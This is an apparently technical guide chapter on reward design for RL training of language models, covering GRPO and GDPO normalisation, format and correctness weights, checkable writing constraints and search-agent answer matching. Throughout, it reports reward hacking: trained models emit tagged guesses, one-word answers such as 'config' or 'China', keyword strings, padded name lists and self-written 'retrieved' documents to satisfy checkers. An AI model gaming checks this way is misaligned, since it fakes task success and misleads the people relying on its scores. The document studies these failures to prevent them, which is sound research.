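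Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compared gating a reward with lowering its weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping to a length limit, like following a format, is much easier to learn than mathematics. In a related run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model's answers to AIME problems exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made them exceed it more often.

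Then they paid the length reward only for correct answers. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent, and accuracy on three of the other four test sets fell by about a point. The gate did what it was designed to do and put length second. GRPO did not turn the extra room into a general gain in accuracy. (The untrained model scored 55.4 per cent on AIME, with 85.6 per cent of its answers over the limit.)

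### When a three-level reward is hacked

Many recipes write the combination as three levels instead of a sum. A correct answer earns α, a wrong answer in the right format earns β, and anything else earns γ. In an appendix to *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues work out when training on such a reward goes wrong. They assume that every correct answer is also well formatted, as it is when the checker looks only in the required slot. The reward can then be rewritten as

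$$R = (\alpha - \beta)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + (\beta - \gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{formatted}] + \gamma$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last γ is the same for every output, so it has no effect on the expected update. What remains is a sum with weights α − β and β − γ. The 0.7/0.3 reward is the case α = 1, β = 0.3, γ = 0.

Next they ask which reasoning the update favours. Let P_c be the model's probability of answering a given prompt correctly and P_f its probability of using the right format. The update pulls the model towards a mixture of the reasoning that leads to correct answers and the reasoning that leads to well-formatted ones, right or wrong. The two parts have the weights

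$$(\alpha - \beta)\,P_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\beta - \gamma)\,P_f$$

Each weight includes the probability of success, so training favours whatever the model can already do. On a prompt where P_c is 0.05 and P_f is 0.9, the 0.7/0.3 reward gives a weight of 0.035 to correctness and 0.27 to format, so 89 per cent of the total weight favours well-formatted answers, correct or not. On an easier prompt with P_c at 0.6, the format share falls to 39 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model will tend to hack a reward with α > β > γ on problems that are hard to solve and easy to format.

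The derivation shows that only the differences between reward levels affect training, so making β negative does not by itself discourage well-formatted wrong answers. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 train the model exactly as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 do, which is R1's equal weighting of format and correctness. To weaken the format term, a developer has to move β closer to γ. Setting them equal removes the format reward.

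Zhou and colleagues also give a debiased reward, which divides each part by the probability that was inflating or shrinking it:

$$R^{\ddagger} = \frac{\alpha - \beta}{P_c}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + \frac{\beta - \gamma}{P_f}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{formatted}]$$

They suggest estimating P_c and P_f from the shares of correct and well-formatted rollouts in each batch. The pull then splits 70 to 30 between correctness and format on every prompt, hard or easy, matching the reward weights. In the mixed group, where the shares are 1/8 and 5/8, the correct rollout gets 0.7/0.125 + 0.3/0.625 = 6.08 and the wrong but well-formatted ones get 0.48. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +2.63 for the correct rollout, −0.27 for the wrong but well-formatted ones and −0.52 for the rest, so well-formatted wrong answers now become less likely.

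This fix is attractive in theory, but the paper's main experiments test a different training method. The worked groups show two weaknesses. A single lucky answer on a hard prompt earns a very large reward, which makes training noisier if the code doesn't then normalise rewards within each group. And when a group has no correct rollout, the estimate of P_c is zero, the correctness term disappears, and GRPO turns the remaining reward into +1 and −1 as before.

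### Changing the normalisation

Since the division by the standard deviation is what cancels the weight, a developer can leave it out and use

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

This variant is called Dr. GRPO, and Chenebaux used it for the format stage of Nautile-370M. Another option is to normalise each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards. Liu and colleagues call this Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO):

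$$A_i = w_c\,\frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)} + w_f\,\frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}$$

Here c_i and f_i are the correctness and format rewards of rollout i. A reward that doesn't vary within the group contributes zero. A last step normalises the results across the batch of prompts so that the advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards.

The table shows both methods applied to the two groups from the start of this section, before GDPO's batch step. The rows use different scales, so comparisons are useful only within a row.

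| Method and format weight | None correct: formatted / unformatted | One correct: correct | One correct: wrong, formatted | One correct: wrong, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 0.3 | ±1.00 | +2.36 | +0.08 | −0.90 |
| No division, 0.3 | ±0.15 | +0.725 | +0.025 | −0.275 |
| No division, 0.01 | ±0.005 | +0.870 | −0.120 | −0.130 |
| GDPO, 0.3 | ±0.30 | +2.08 | −0.03 | −0.65 |
| GDPO, 0.01 | ±0.01 | +2.63 | −0.37 | −0.39 |

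With either method, a small weight stays small on a prompt that no rollout solves. With GDPO, this holds only if at least one other prompt in the batch has a correct rollout. Otherwise, the batch step divides by a small spread, which cancels the weight.

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to address another fault. With two rollouts, two binary rewards and a standard deviation computed with n − 1, GRPO assigns advantages of ±0.71 whether the better rollout passes one more check than the other or two more. GDPO assigns ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. If one rollout passes only the format check and the other only the correctness check, equal weights give both a total of 1, so GRPO assigns them the same advantage.

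The evidence on leaving out the division is mixed. It rescued Wang's agents, but when Liu and colleagues tried it on tool calling with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an average of 0 per cent of outputs over five runs were in the correct format, against 76.3 per cent with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy was about the same, at 29.3 per cent without the division and 30.2 per cent with it. The likely reason is the scale of the rewards. Correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format reward had little weight in any group. With the division, format supplied the full signal in groups whose tool calls all had the same correctness score. If so, this model learned its format through the same amplification that ruined Wang's agents. A developer who leaves out the division should at least put the rewards on comparable scales. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVLThinkerV2*,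 add that when one run trains a model on several tasks, leaving out the division lets the tasks with the most variable rewards dominate.

The most relevant support for GDPO comes from the same tool-calling test, which rewarded both format and correctness. The 1.5B model reached 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and its format compliance was 80.7 and 76.3 per cent respectively. With a 3B model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of compliance. GDPO also benefited from the gate described above. Gating the length reward raised its accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and this was the only one of the four combinations to beat the untrained model's 55.4 per cent.

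Outside that group's own experiments the results are mixed:

- In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to combine a checklist reward for following the prompt with a reward for human preference. Faithfulness to the prompt rose by 10.5 per cent and the preference score by 3.5 per cent, whereas training on either reward alone made the other measure worse. The same paper also compares GDPO directly with GRPO and reports that GDPO was more effective.
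- Hu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter vision model with GRPO and with GDPO. Across nine visual reasoning benchmarks the averages were 71.2 and 71.0, and the largest difference, 2.9 points on a mathematics test, favoured GRPO.
- In Wang's game, a GDPO-style version of the prediction reward did not collapse, but its two runs completed 27.9 and 32.1 per cent of tasks in the final evaluation, both below their baselines.
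- Verma tried four versions of a similar per-reward scheme on a search agent, and none beat a single gated reward. Verma's explanation is that answer quality, grounding and cost moved together, since attempts that searched well tended to be better grounded and to cost more. Normalising the rewards for them separately therefore gave updates that partly cancelled. One version was unstable and another ran out of memory, which makes this weaker evidence than four failures would suggest.

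GDPO is still not a safe default for format rewards, but it is worth trying when the format and correctness rewards have very different scales, or when many groups contain no correct answer and the developer wants a low format weight to limit the format reward's influence.

### A testbed where the sum worked

A weighted sum is often less risky than the arithmetic so far suggests. A small testbed built on GSM8K in 2026 compared format and correctness rewards separately and together. It used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems. The prompt included instructions to give step-by-step working and a final answer in tags. One run rewarded only the tags, another rewarded any output containing the correct number, and a third gave 0.3 for the tags and 0.7 for the correct number. The accuracy below counts the last number in the output as the answer, which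 was the most faithful of three extraction rules in a separate check.

| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.3 format + 0.7 correct number | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The format-only run is a clear case of reward hacking even in the strict sense, since the trained model was far worse than the untrained one. Most of the accuracy loss came by step 20, when compliance was 0.968 and accuracy had already dropped to 0.060. After that, nearly every rollout earned the full reward, so the advantages shrank towards zero, and the reward gave the model no incentive to recover the lost accuracy. Because a tagged guess earns as much as a worked solution, the model may have learned to skip the working, which a model this small can hardly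 do without.

Rewarding the sum of format and correctness raised both measures. Accuracy ended within 0.01 of the run that rewarded only the correct number, but that run had almost stopped producing tags. Adding the format term therefore kept the output usable with almost no loss of accuracy.

The inequality from the worked groups explains why training on the summed reward did not end up like the format-only run. At the start, 39 per cent of outputs had the tags and about 38 per cent contained the correct number. For an average group, the format side is 0.3 × 0.61 = 0.18 and the correctness side is 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.26, so a wrong answer in tags already scored below the mean at the first step. Groups with no correct rollout were also rare. If all problems had been equally hard, such groups would have made up about 2 per cent of the total, though the true share must have been higher. As compliance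 rose, the format term varied less within each group, so correctness supplied more of the signal. Accuracy dipped at first, to 0.223 at step 20, while the model was learning the tags fastest.

The same calculation suggests that, with 39 per cent compliance and the same weights, this recipe would stop working once fewer than about 26 per cent of outputs contained the correct number. Below that level, a wrong answer in tags would score above the average group's mean. Many components start below it on the tasks their developers most want to improve.

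Each result comes from one random seed and an evaluation on 50 problems, so the gap between 0.325 and 0.335 is not meaningful, but the fall from 0.228 to 0.025 is too large to attribute to chance in the evaluation. The format-only run also used different hardware from the other two, which is why its starting values differ. Some of the pattern may be specific to a half-billion-parameter model. When a 1.5-billion-parameter version was rewarded only for the correct number, its format compliance rose from 0.230 to 0.398 instead of falling. Chaudhry's format-only run, on a 4-billion-parameter model, improved accuracy on GSM8K.

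A developer can make the same estimate for another component before choosing weights. To do this, the developer samples eight outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, scores them for format and correctness, and counts the groups in which no output is correct. If there are many such groups, the developer should first remove the hardest prompts or train the model on worked examples, because lowering the format weight will not change what GRPO learns from those groups.

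## Training models to obey checkable writing constraints

A developer can add a correctness reward to a format reward only when there are reference answers, and most writing tasks have none. For example, no list of accepted strings could cover every good explanation of why Ana Duarte resigned. But writing instructions often include conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and developers have built benchmarks and rewards from those conditions alone.

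### A request and its constraints

A prompt of this kind combines a request ("Explain why the finance minister resigned") with constraints on the output ("Include exactly five numbers"). A checker tests each constraint, but nothing tests whether the output fulfils the request, so an output of "1 2 3 4 5" gets full marks.

The best-known benchmark of this type, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, mostly on length, keywords and layout. Good scores on it do not carry over well to other constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, passed 82.4 per cent of IFEval prompts but 24.3 per cent of a set covering 52 unfamiliar types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 new types. Some are practical, such as a fixed output template,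 while others are closer to word games, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The team checked the prompts by hand to avoid constraints that would rule out a proper answer to the request.

The same checkers can supply a training reward. For a prompt with n constraints, a common version is

$$r_{\text{ver}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

where v_i is 1 if the output satisfies constraint i and 0 otherwise. An output that meets three constraints out of four earns 0.75.

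Checkable constraints are now used both to train models and to compare them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, includes 14,000 synthetic prompts whose constraints can all be checked in Python. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, which compares AI models, includes IFBench. These constraints are attractive because a script counts words exactly, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time.

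### First reports of over-optimisation

*Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR, and half of its 30,000 training prompts included constraints. An output earned 10 if it passed the check and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty for diverging from the original model, with the penalty's strength set by a coefficient β. When the developers trained on constraint prompts with β at 0.01, the lowest value they tried, some outputs satisfied the checker but had no meaningful content.

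They also printed a set of healthier outputs from a run with β at 0.1, but one of those looks just as bad. The prompt asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs. The output was "Paragraph 1" through "Paragraph 5", with no length.

The released 8B model's scores show no such damage. Reinforcement learning raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 82.4 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 34.5. (AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model judge prefers an answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.) But the gain in compliance was small, and the developers had chosen the checkpoint carefully. Some runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, and those models tended to do worse on other tests.

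Pyatkin and colleagues improved the same model much more. They started from the version that had finished preference training but not reinforcement learning, and trained it with GRPO.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

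Training on the constraint reward alone lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by more than a third. One prompt posed a word problem about a flower shop's profits and required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords, including "interview" and "shoulder". The over-optimised output kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers.

The last row of the table shows their remedy, which adds the score of a general reward model trained on preference data. If V is the constraint reward and S the reward model's score, the final reward F is

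$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. With this reward, the drop in AlpacaEval score shrank from 12.2 points to 1.9, but the model kept less than a quarter of the IFBench gain. Lighter training may explain some of that shortfall, because this run used eight rollouts per prompt and stopped at 1,100 steps, compared with the standard 16 rollouts and around 2,000 steps.

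With one constraint, the formula still gives 0.5 to a string of keywords that passes and 0 to a good answer that narrowly fails. In a group with only those two kinds of rollout, training favours the keyword strings, just as it would without the reward model. The reward model only helps in groups where at least one good answer passes.

*Tulu 3* advises against adding reward-model scores to a checker's reward because doing so made its results noisier. However, it tested this on GSM8K, a set of math problems where the checker already tests the answer and a reward model has little to add. With writing constraints, the checker tests only whether the response obeys them, so only the reward model measures how well the response meets the rest of the request.

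*QUBRIC* (2026) reports the same trade-off from separate experiments. A baseline trained on checkable constraints reached 89.4 on IFEval but got worse on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. Training against written criteria for each prompt raised the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 71.0 to 76.5 but lowered IFEval by 1.7 points.

### Full marks for empty answers

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in leading commercial and open models. They measured constraint satisfaction and response quality on IFBench. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of prompts on which the output passes the checks. Response quality is a 1-to-10 rating of how well the output answers the request, averaged over three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

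Models that satisfied more constraints tended to write worse responses. All of them scored well when they received the request without the constraint. Adding it lowered the quality of their responses, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

DeepSeek V4 Pro provides the clearest example. Asked only for an explanation, it wrote a full one, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, its entire output was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That passed the checker but scored 2.00 for quality. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis uses only the constraint scores from IFBench to assess instruction following, so an output like this counts as a success.

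The correlation would probably appear even without training on checkers. A model can write a better answer by ignoring a difficult constraint, and so failing the check, than by obeying it. The judges rate the output against the request alone, so an answer in which every word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly however skilfully the model wrote it. The models also differ in size, training data and much else. Although it is only one example, the DeepSeek output is harder to excuse, because a proper explanation can include five numbers.

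Better evidence comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality responses. The two checkpoints in each pair share the same earlier training, which avoids most of the differences that complicate comparisons between commercial models. But the reinforcement learning covered other tasks as well as constraints, and any of them could have contributed to the drop in quality.

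### Training runs that isolate the reward

To test the reward itself, Yoon and colleagues trained models on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The five settings were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning stage before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. With the constraint-only reward, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but response quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

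Some of that fall could be unavoidable, since obeying awkward rules can make an answer worse. To see how much, Yoon and colleagues grouped the prompts by whether the output met the constraints before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where the original model had failed and the trained one passed, and by 1.26 where both had passed. The loss in the second group was avoidable, because the original models had already met those constraints with better answers.

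In one such case, the prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. Qwen3-1.7B originally wrote three sensible sentences, which passed and scored 7 for quality. After training, its entire answer was the word "config", which also passed but scored 1. Both answers earn the same reward, but training probably moved the model to the shorter one because a one-word answer can't break the rule, whereas a proper explanation does in some rollouts. GRPO then favours the one-word answers in those groups. This fits the broader results, since quality fell furthest on constraints about individual words, where the original models failed most often. Outputs for those constraints also became much shorter after training.

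The quality ratings in these experiments come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and no people rated the outputs. Model judges often favour longer answers and certain layouts, which could exaggerate the loss when answers shrink, although the problem with "config" is obvious without a judge. Length alone does not explain this judge's ratings, because answers in another of the study's runs averaged 1,677 tokens and scored only 1.91 for quality.

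### The term that the constraint reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the reward is missing. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. A good response is one that is probable given both x and c, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor it leaves out is the same for every response, so it makes no difference to which one is best. In logarithms, the best response is the one with the highest value of

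$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is high when the response satisfies the constraints, and the checker's reward is a proxy for it. The second term is high when the response is a likely reply to the request alone. The constraint-only reward has no counterpart to this second term.

With a perfect checker, p(c | x, y) is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails, so the best response is the most probable reply to the request among those that pass. "Config" passes, but it is a very improbable reply to someone who wants a function explained.

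The model's own probabilities give an estimate of the second term. Yoon and colleagues average the log-probability of the response's tokens, using the model as it was before training (π_ref) and showing it only the request:

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, this average was −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22 per cent. After constraint-only training it was −5.91, or about 0.3 per cent.

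The usual drift penalty doesn't preserve quality while letting the model learn the constraints, because it compares the trained and original models on the full prompt, including the constraints. A strong enough penalty can protect quality, but only by preventing most of the learning. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, to 0.05, quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

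The derivation identifies the missing term but does not prove that restoring it produces good writing, because a probable reply can still be poor. Yoon and colleagues showed this by giving passing responses a bonus that grew with their likelihood. Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive answers, because a phrase becomes very predictable once the model has written it several times. The average log-likelihood rose to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91, lower than under the constraint-only reward.

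### Three likelihood regions

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) rewards a response for having a normal likelihood instead of a high one. Before training, the original model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. The program scores both against the request alone, without the constraints. The score of the constrained response sets the lower bound ℓ₀, and the score of the unconstrained response sets the upper bound ℓ₁.

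During training, the reward depends on where a rollout's likelihood ℓ falls:

| Likelihood | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | r_ver | The response may answer the request less well than the original model did |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | r_ver + 0.1, if r_ver is above 0 | The response is about as natural a reply as the original model's |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | The response may be inflating its likelihood, for example by repetition |

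If ℓ₀ happens to exceed ℓ₁, no response can get the bonus, and only the zero above ℓ₁ applies.

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, with ℓ₀ = −1.6 and ℓ₁ = −0.9. A proper explanation that passes, with a likelihood of −1.3, earns 1.1. "Config", at −6, earns 1.0, and a page of repeated phrases at −0.4 earns 0 even if it passes. In groups where every rollout passes and only some fall in the middle region, GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the bonus, so a small bonus has as much effect as a large one. This probably helps to explain why quality held up for every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried on Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.001 to 1.0. But a proper explanation that fails the constraint earns 0, less than "config", so CALIF has the same gap as Pyatkin and colleagues' formula.

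Across the five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, and quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. Where the original model had failed and the trained one passed, quality fell by 0.28 points instead of 2.05. However, constraint satisfaction improved only 43 per cent as much as it did with the constraint-only reward, and ended about ten points lower.

The runs on Qwen3-1.7B show which part of the method costs the most compliance.

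| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
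| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Removing the upper bound recovers less than two points of constraint satisfaction. All of the lost compliance returns when the lower bound is removed, but so do the short, empty answers. Much of the extra compliance from the constraint-only reward therefore seems to have come from such answers, so the ten-point drop overstates what a developer loses by giving it up. A component can also run the checker on its own output and sample again after a failure. This recovers some compliance but requires extra calls, and a word counter cannot detect that an answer is empty.

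Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on three benchmarks that score responses against written criteria, including some about content. The CALIF models beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and the constraint-only models did so in 14. The constraint-only models beat the CALIF models in only four comparisons, all about format, the category closest to the training constraints.

A developer could use a model judge for the bonus instead. With Tülu 3 8B, a larger Qwen3 judge gave slightly better quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) and slightly lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 against 29.78). Qwen3-4B with reasoning showed the same pattern. The judge's lead in quality may be partly an artefact, since the evaluation used the same prompt as the judge. The results are close enough to choose based on compute, and CALIF uses less because it needs only one extra pass through a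 model that most training setups already hold in memory.

### Making the content a constraint

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues at AI21 Labs, 2026) changes the prompts as well as the reward. Each prompt gives the model a topic and usually an outline, and attaches constraints to individual sections. In one task, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section had to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and cover the event's origins. A program checks the first two constraints, and a model judge checks the third.

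These constraints are scoped, so the checker or judge sees only the section concerned. Goldstein and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 305 constraints, of which people considered 78 unmet. The judge wrongly accepted 68 of those 78 when given the whole document, and 45 when given only the relevant passage. Scoping raised its F1 score, averaged over met and unmet constraints, from 0.54 to 0.73, but the judge still misses more than half of the failures.

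The score for a document with an outline is

$$0.1 \times \text{structure} + 0.9 \times \text{body}$$

where structure is the share of outline requirements met, and body is the share of all other constraints met. Goldstein and colleagues write that a document which satisfies every formatting constraint without meaningful content scores close to zero. That is true only if formatting means the outline. The body also includes word counts, languages and capital letters, in roughly equal numbers to the judged constraints. A document that met all the checkable constraints and none of the judged ones would score about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The formula still gives a model a strong reason to write the content, because that is where the other 0.45 comes from.

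They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on their own training set, LIFT-Train, and separately on IFTrain, the constraint-only training set that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench. On IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the 1911–12 Xinhai Revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The whole chapter read:

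```
China
```

It earned the full reward of 1.0. By step 390, 38 per cent of answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. On LIFT-Train, such answers never appeared, and the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

Shorter answers aren't always worse. *SciIF* (2026), a study of scientific instructions, describes a model that was trained with checkers and learned to stop early and compress its text while still doing the task. The IFTrain run, by contrast, produced "China" in place of a chapter, as well as empty headings and long repetitions of a single phrase.

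The contrast in length overstates the effect of the reward. LIFT-Train prompts ask for documents, often with a paragraph in every section, which no model could write in 18 words. Goldstein and colleagues therefore trained on a version without outlines, written in the style of IFEval prompts but still scored for content, and saw no collapse in length. This makes it more likely that the content reward prevented the collapse, but the topics still differed, since LIFT draws its topics from Wikipedia and IFTrain mostly uses ordinary chat requests. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the reward and keeping the prompts the same.

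| Benchmark | Original Qwen2.5-7B | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Each training set mainly improved the benchmark that resembles it. LIFT-Train's jump on LIFT-Bench is partly circular, because the same judge supplied the reward and the test score. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which use written criteria, resemble neither training set. LIFT-Train raised both scores and IFTrain lowered both, but every change was under two points and could be noise. It is safer to conclude that IFTrain's 16-point gain on IFBench brought no benefit on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench. LIFT-Train added less than a point on IFBench, so it is a poor choice for a component that must obey unusual rules exactly.

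DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model that answered a request for an explanation with five numbers, can write full documents under many constraints when the prompt specifies the required content. On LIFT-Bench, the accompanying benchmark of 784 tasks, it scored 0.94 on documents with outlines, close to the best model's 0.96. On tasks without an outline, where each constraint applies to the whole document, it scored 0.81, and GPT-5.5 fell from 0.96 to 0.71. Almost every model did worse on these tasks even when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with at most ten constraints. Developers can use this finding without any training by listing the required content in the prompt and attaching each constraint to the section it concerns.

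The remaining objection to using a content signal in training is the compute the judge requires. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to verify the checkable constraints and a language model to judge the rest, and removing either one notably reduced performance. It first used a 32-billion-parameter judge, then trained a 7-billion-parameter replacement on that judge's verdicts for about 130,000 instructions. Models trained with the smaller judge performed about as well. Another method, IFDecorator, also has a model check whether the output serves the user's intent.

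## Training search agents on answers, tags and tool calls

Factual questions are easier to score than open-ended writing because they have short reference answers. Developers can therefore train a search agent, a component that looks things up before answering, with a simple script that rewards correct answers. But the agent takes several steps to reach its answer, and the script usually checks only the final answer.

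Suppose a search agent is asked to name the university attended by the auditor who exposed Ana Duarte's ministry. The agent writes its reasoning inside one pair of tags and a search query inside another. The software pauses the agent, runs the search and inserts the passages it finds. The agent reads that the auditor was Paul Lindqvist, searches for Lindqvist's education, reads the new results, and writes the name of a university between answer tags. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the agent can't write the second query until it has read the results of the first. The whole sequence is one rollout. The training program normally leaves the retrieved passages out of the update, because the agent did not write them.

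*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual reward for a search agent's rollout is a weighted sum of format and correctness scores. The format score covers valid tags and well-formed tool calls. Neither score depends on what the searches returned.

Training recipes differ in how much they reward correct format. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) omitted the format reward because its agents produced well-formed output without it. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used two training stages. In the first, which covered 350 questions, an agent received 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format, but nothing for its answer. In the second, it received a reward for its answer and lost 2 for any format error. Without the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B never searched and answered from memory, so rewarding searches was useful here. The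 format rules also had to forbid agents from writing their own "retrieved" documents, which some did without sending a query.

### What each kind of match rewards

Take a simpler question: who reported that the ministry had overstated its tax receipts? The reference answer is "Paul Lindqvist". An agent that isn't sure might answer "Ana Duarte, Maria Costa, Paul Lindqvist, Erik Holm, Jonas Berg". Exact match gives this list 0 and containment match gives it 1. For token F1, two of the list's ten words are in the reference, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1, and

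$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} = 0.33$$

| Answer | Exact match | Containment match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Lindqvist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| auditor Paul Lindqvist | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Lindqvist | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Paul Costa | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The list of five names | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Ana Duarte | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 scores the wrong man, Paul Costa, above the list because he shares a first name with the right one. Adding a plausible name never lowers the score under containment match. F1 does penalize long lists, but a list can still score higher on average than a single guess. Suppose the agent's best candidate is right with probability p and its second-best with probability q. Answering with only the best candidate scores p on average. Answering with both scores ⅔(p + q), since a list of two two-word names with one of them right has an F1 of 0.67.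 Listing both is therefore better whenever q is more than half of p. If five names are equally likely, a single guess averages 0.20 and the full list averages 0.33, whereas exact match gives any list zero.

### Two reports about exact match

Sun and colleagues trained agents with a second language model in place of a search engine. This model wrote the documents, and changing a few words in its prompt made them useful or misleading. In preliminary experiments, they rewarded exact match and found that the agent wrote very long answers to improve its chance of including the correct one. They called this reward hacking and switched to F1. Song and colleagues compared all three kinds of match on Qwen2.5-7B and reported that exact match produced shorter responses than the other two.

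The first report fits containment match but not exact match as normally defined, which gives no reward to a long answer that includes the right name. Song and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their containment runs, where the model often surrounded the correct answer with irrelevant text. Sun and colleagues define exact match in the normal way for their final evaluation, but do not define the version they used as a reward in the preliminary runs. It most likely accepted any answer that contained the reference, in which case the two papers agree.

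The papers also measured different lengths. One describes the length of the answer, and the other describes the length of the whole response, including the reasoning, which can be long even when the answer is short.

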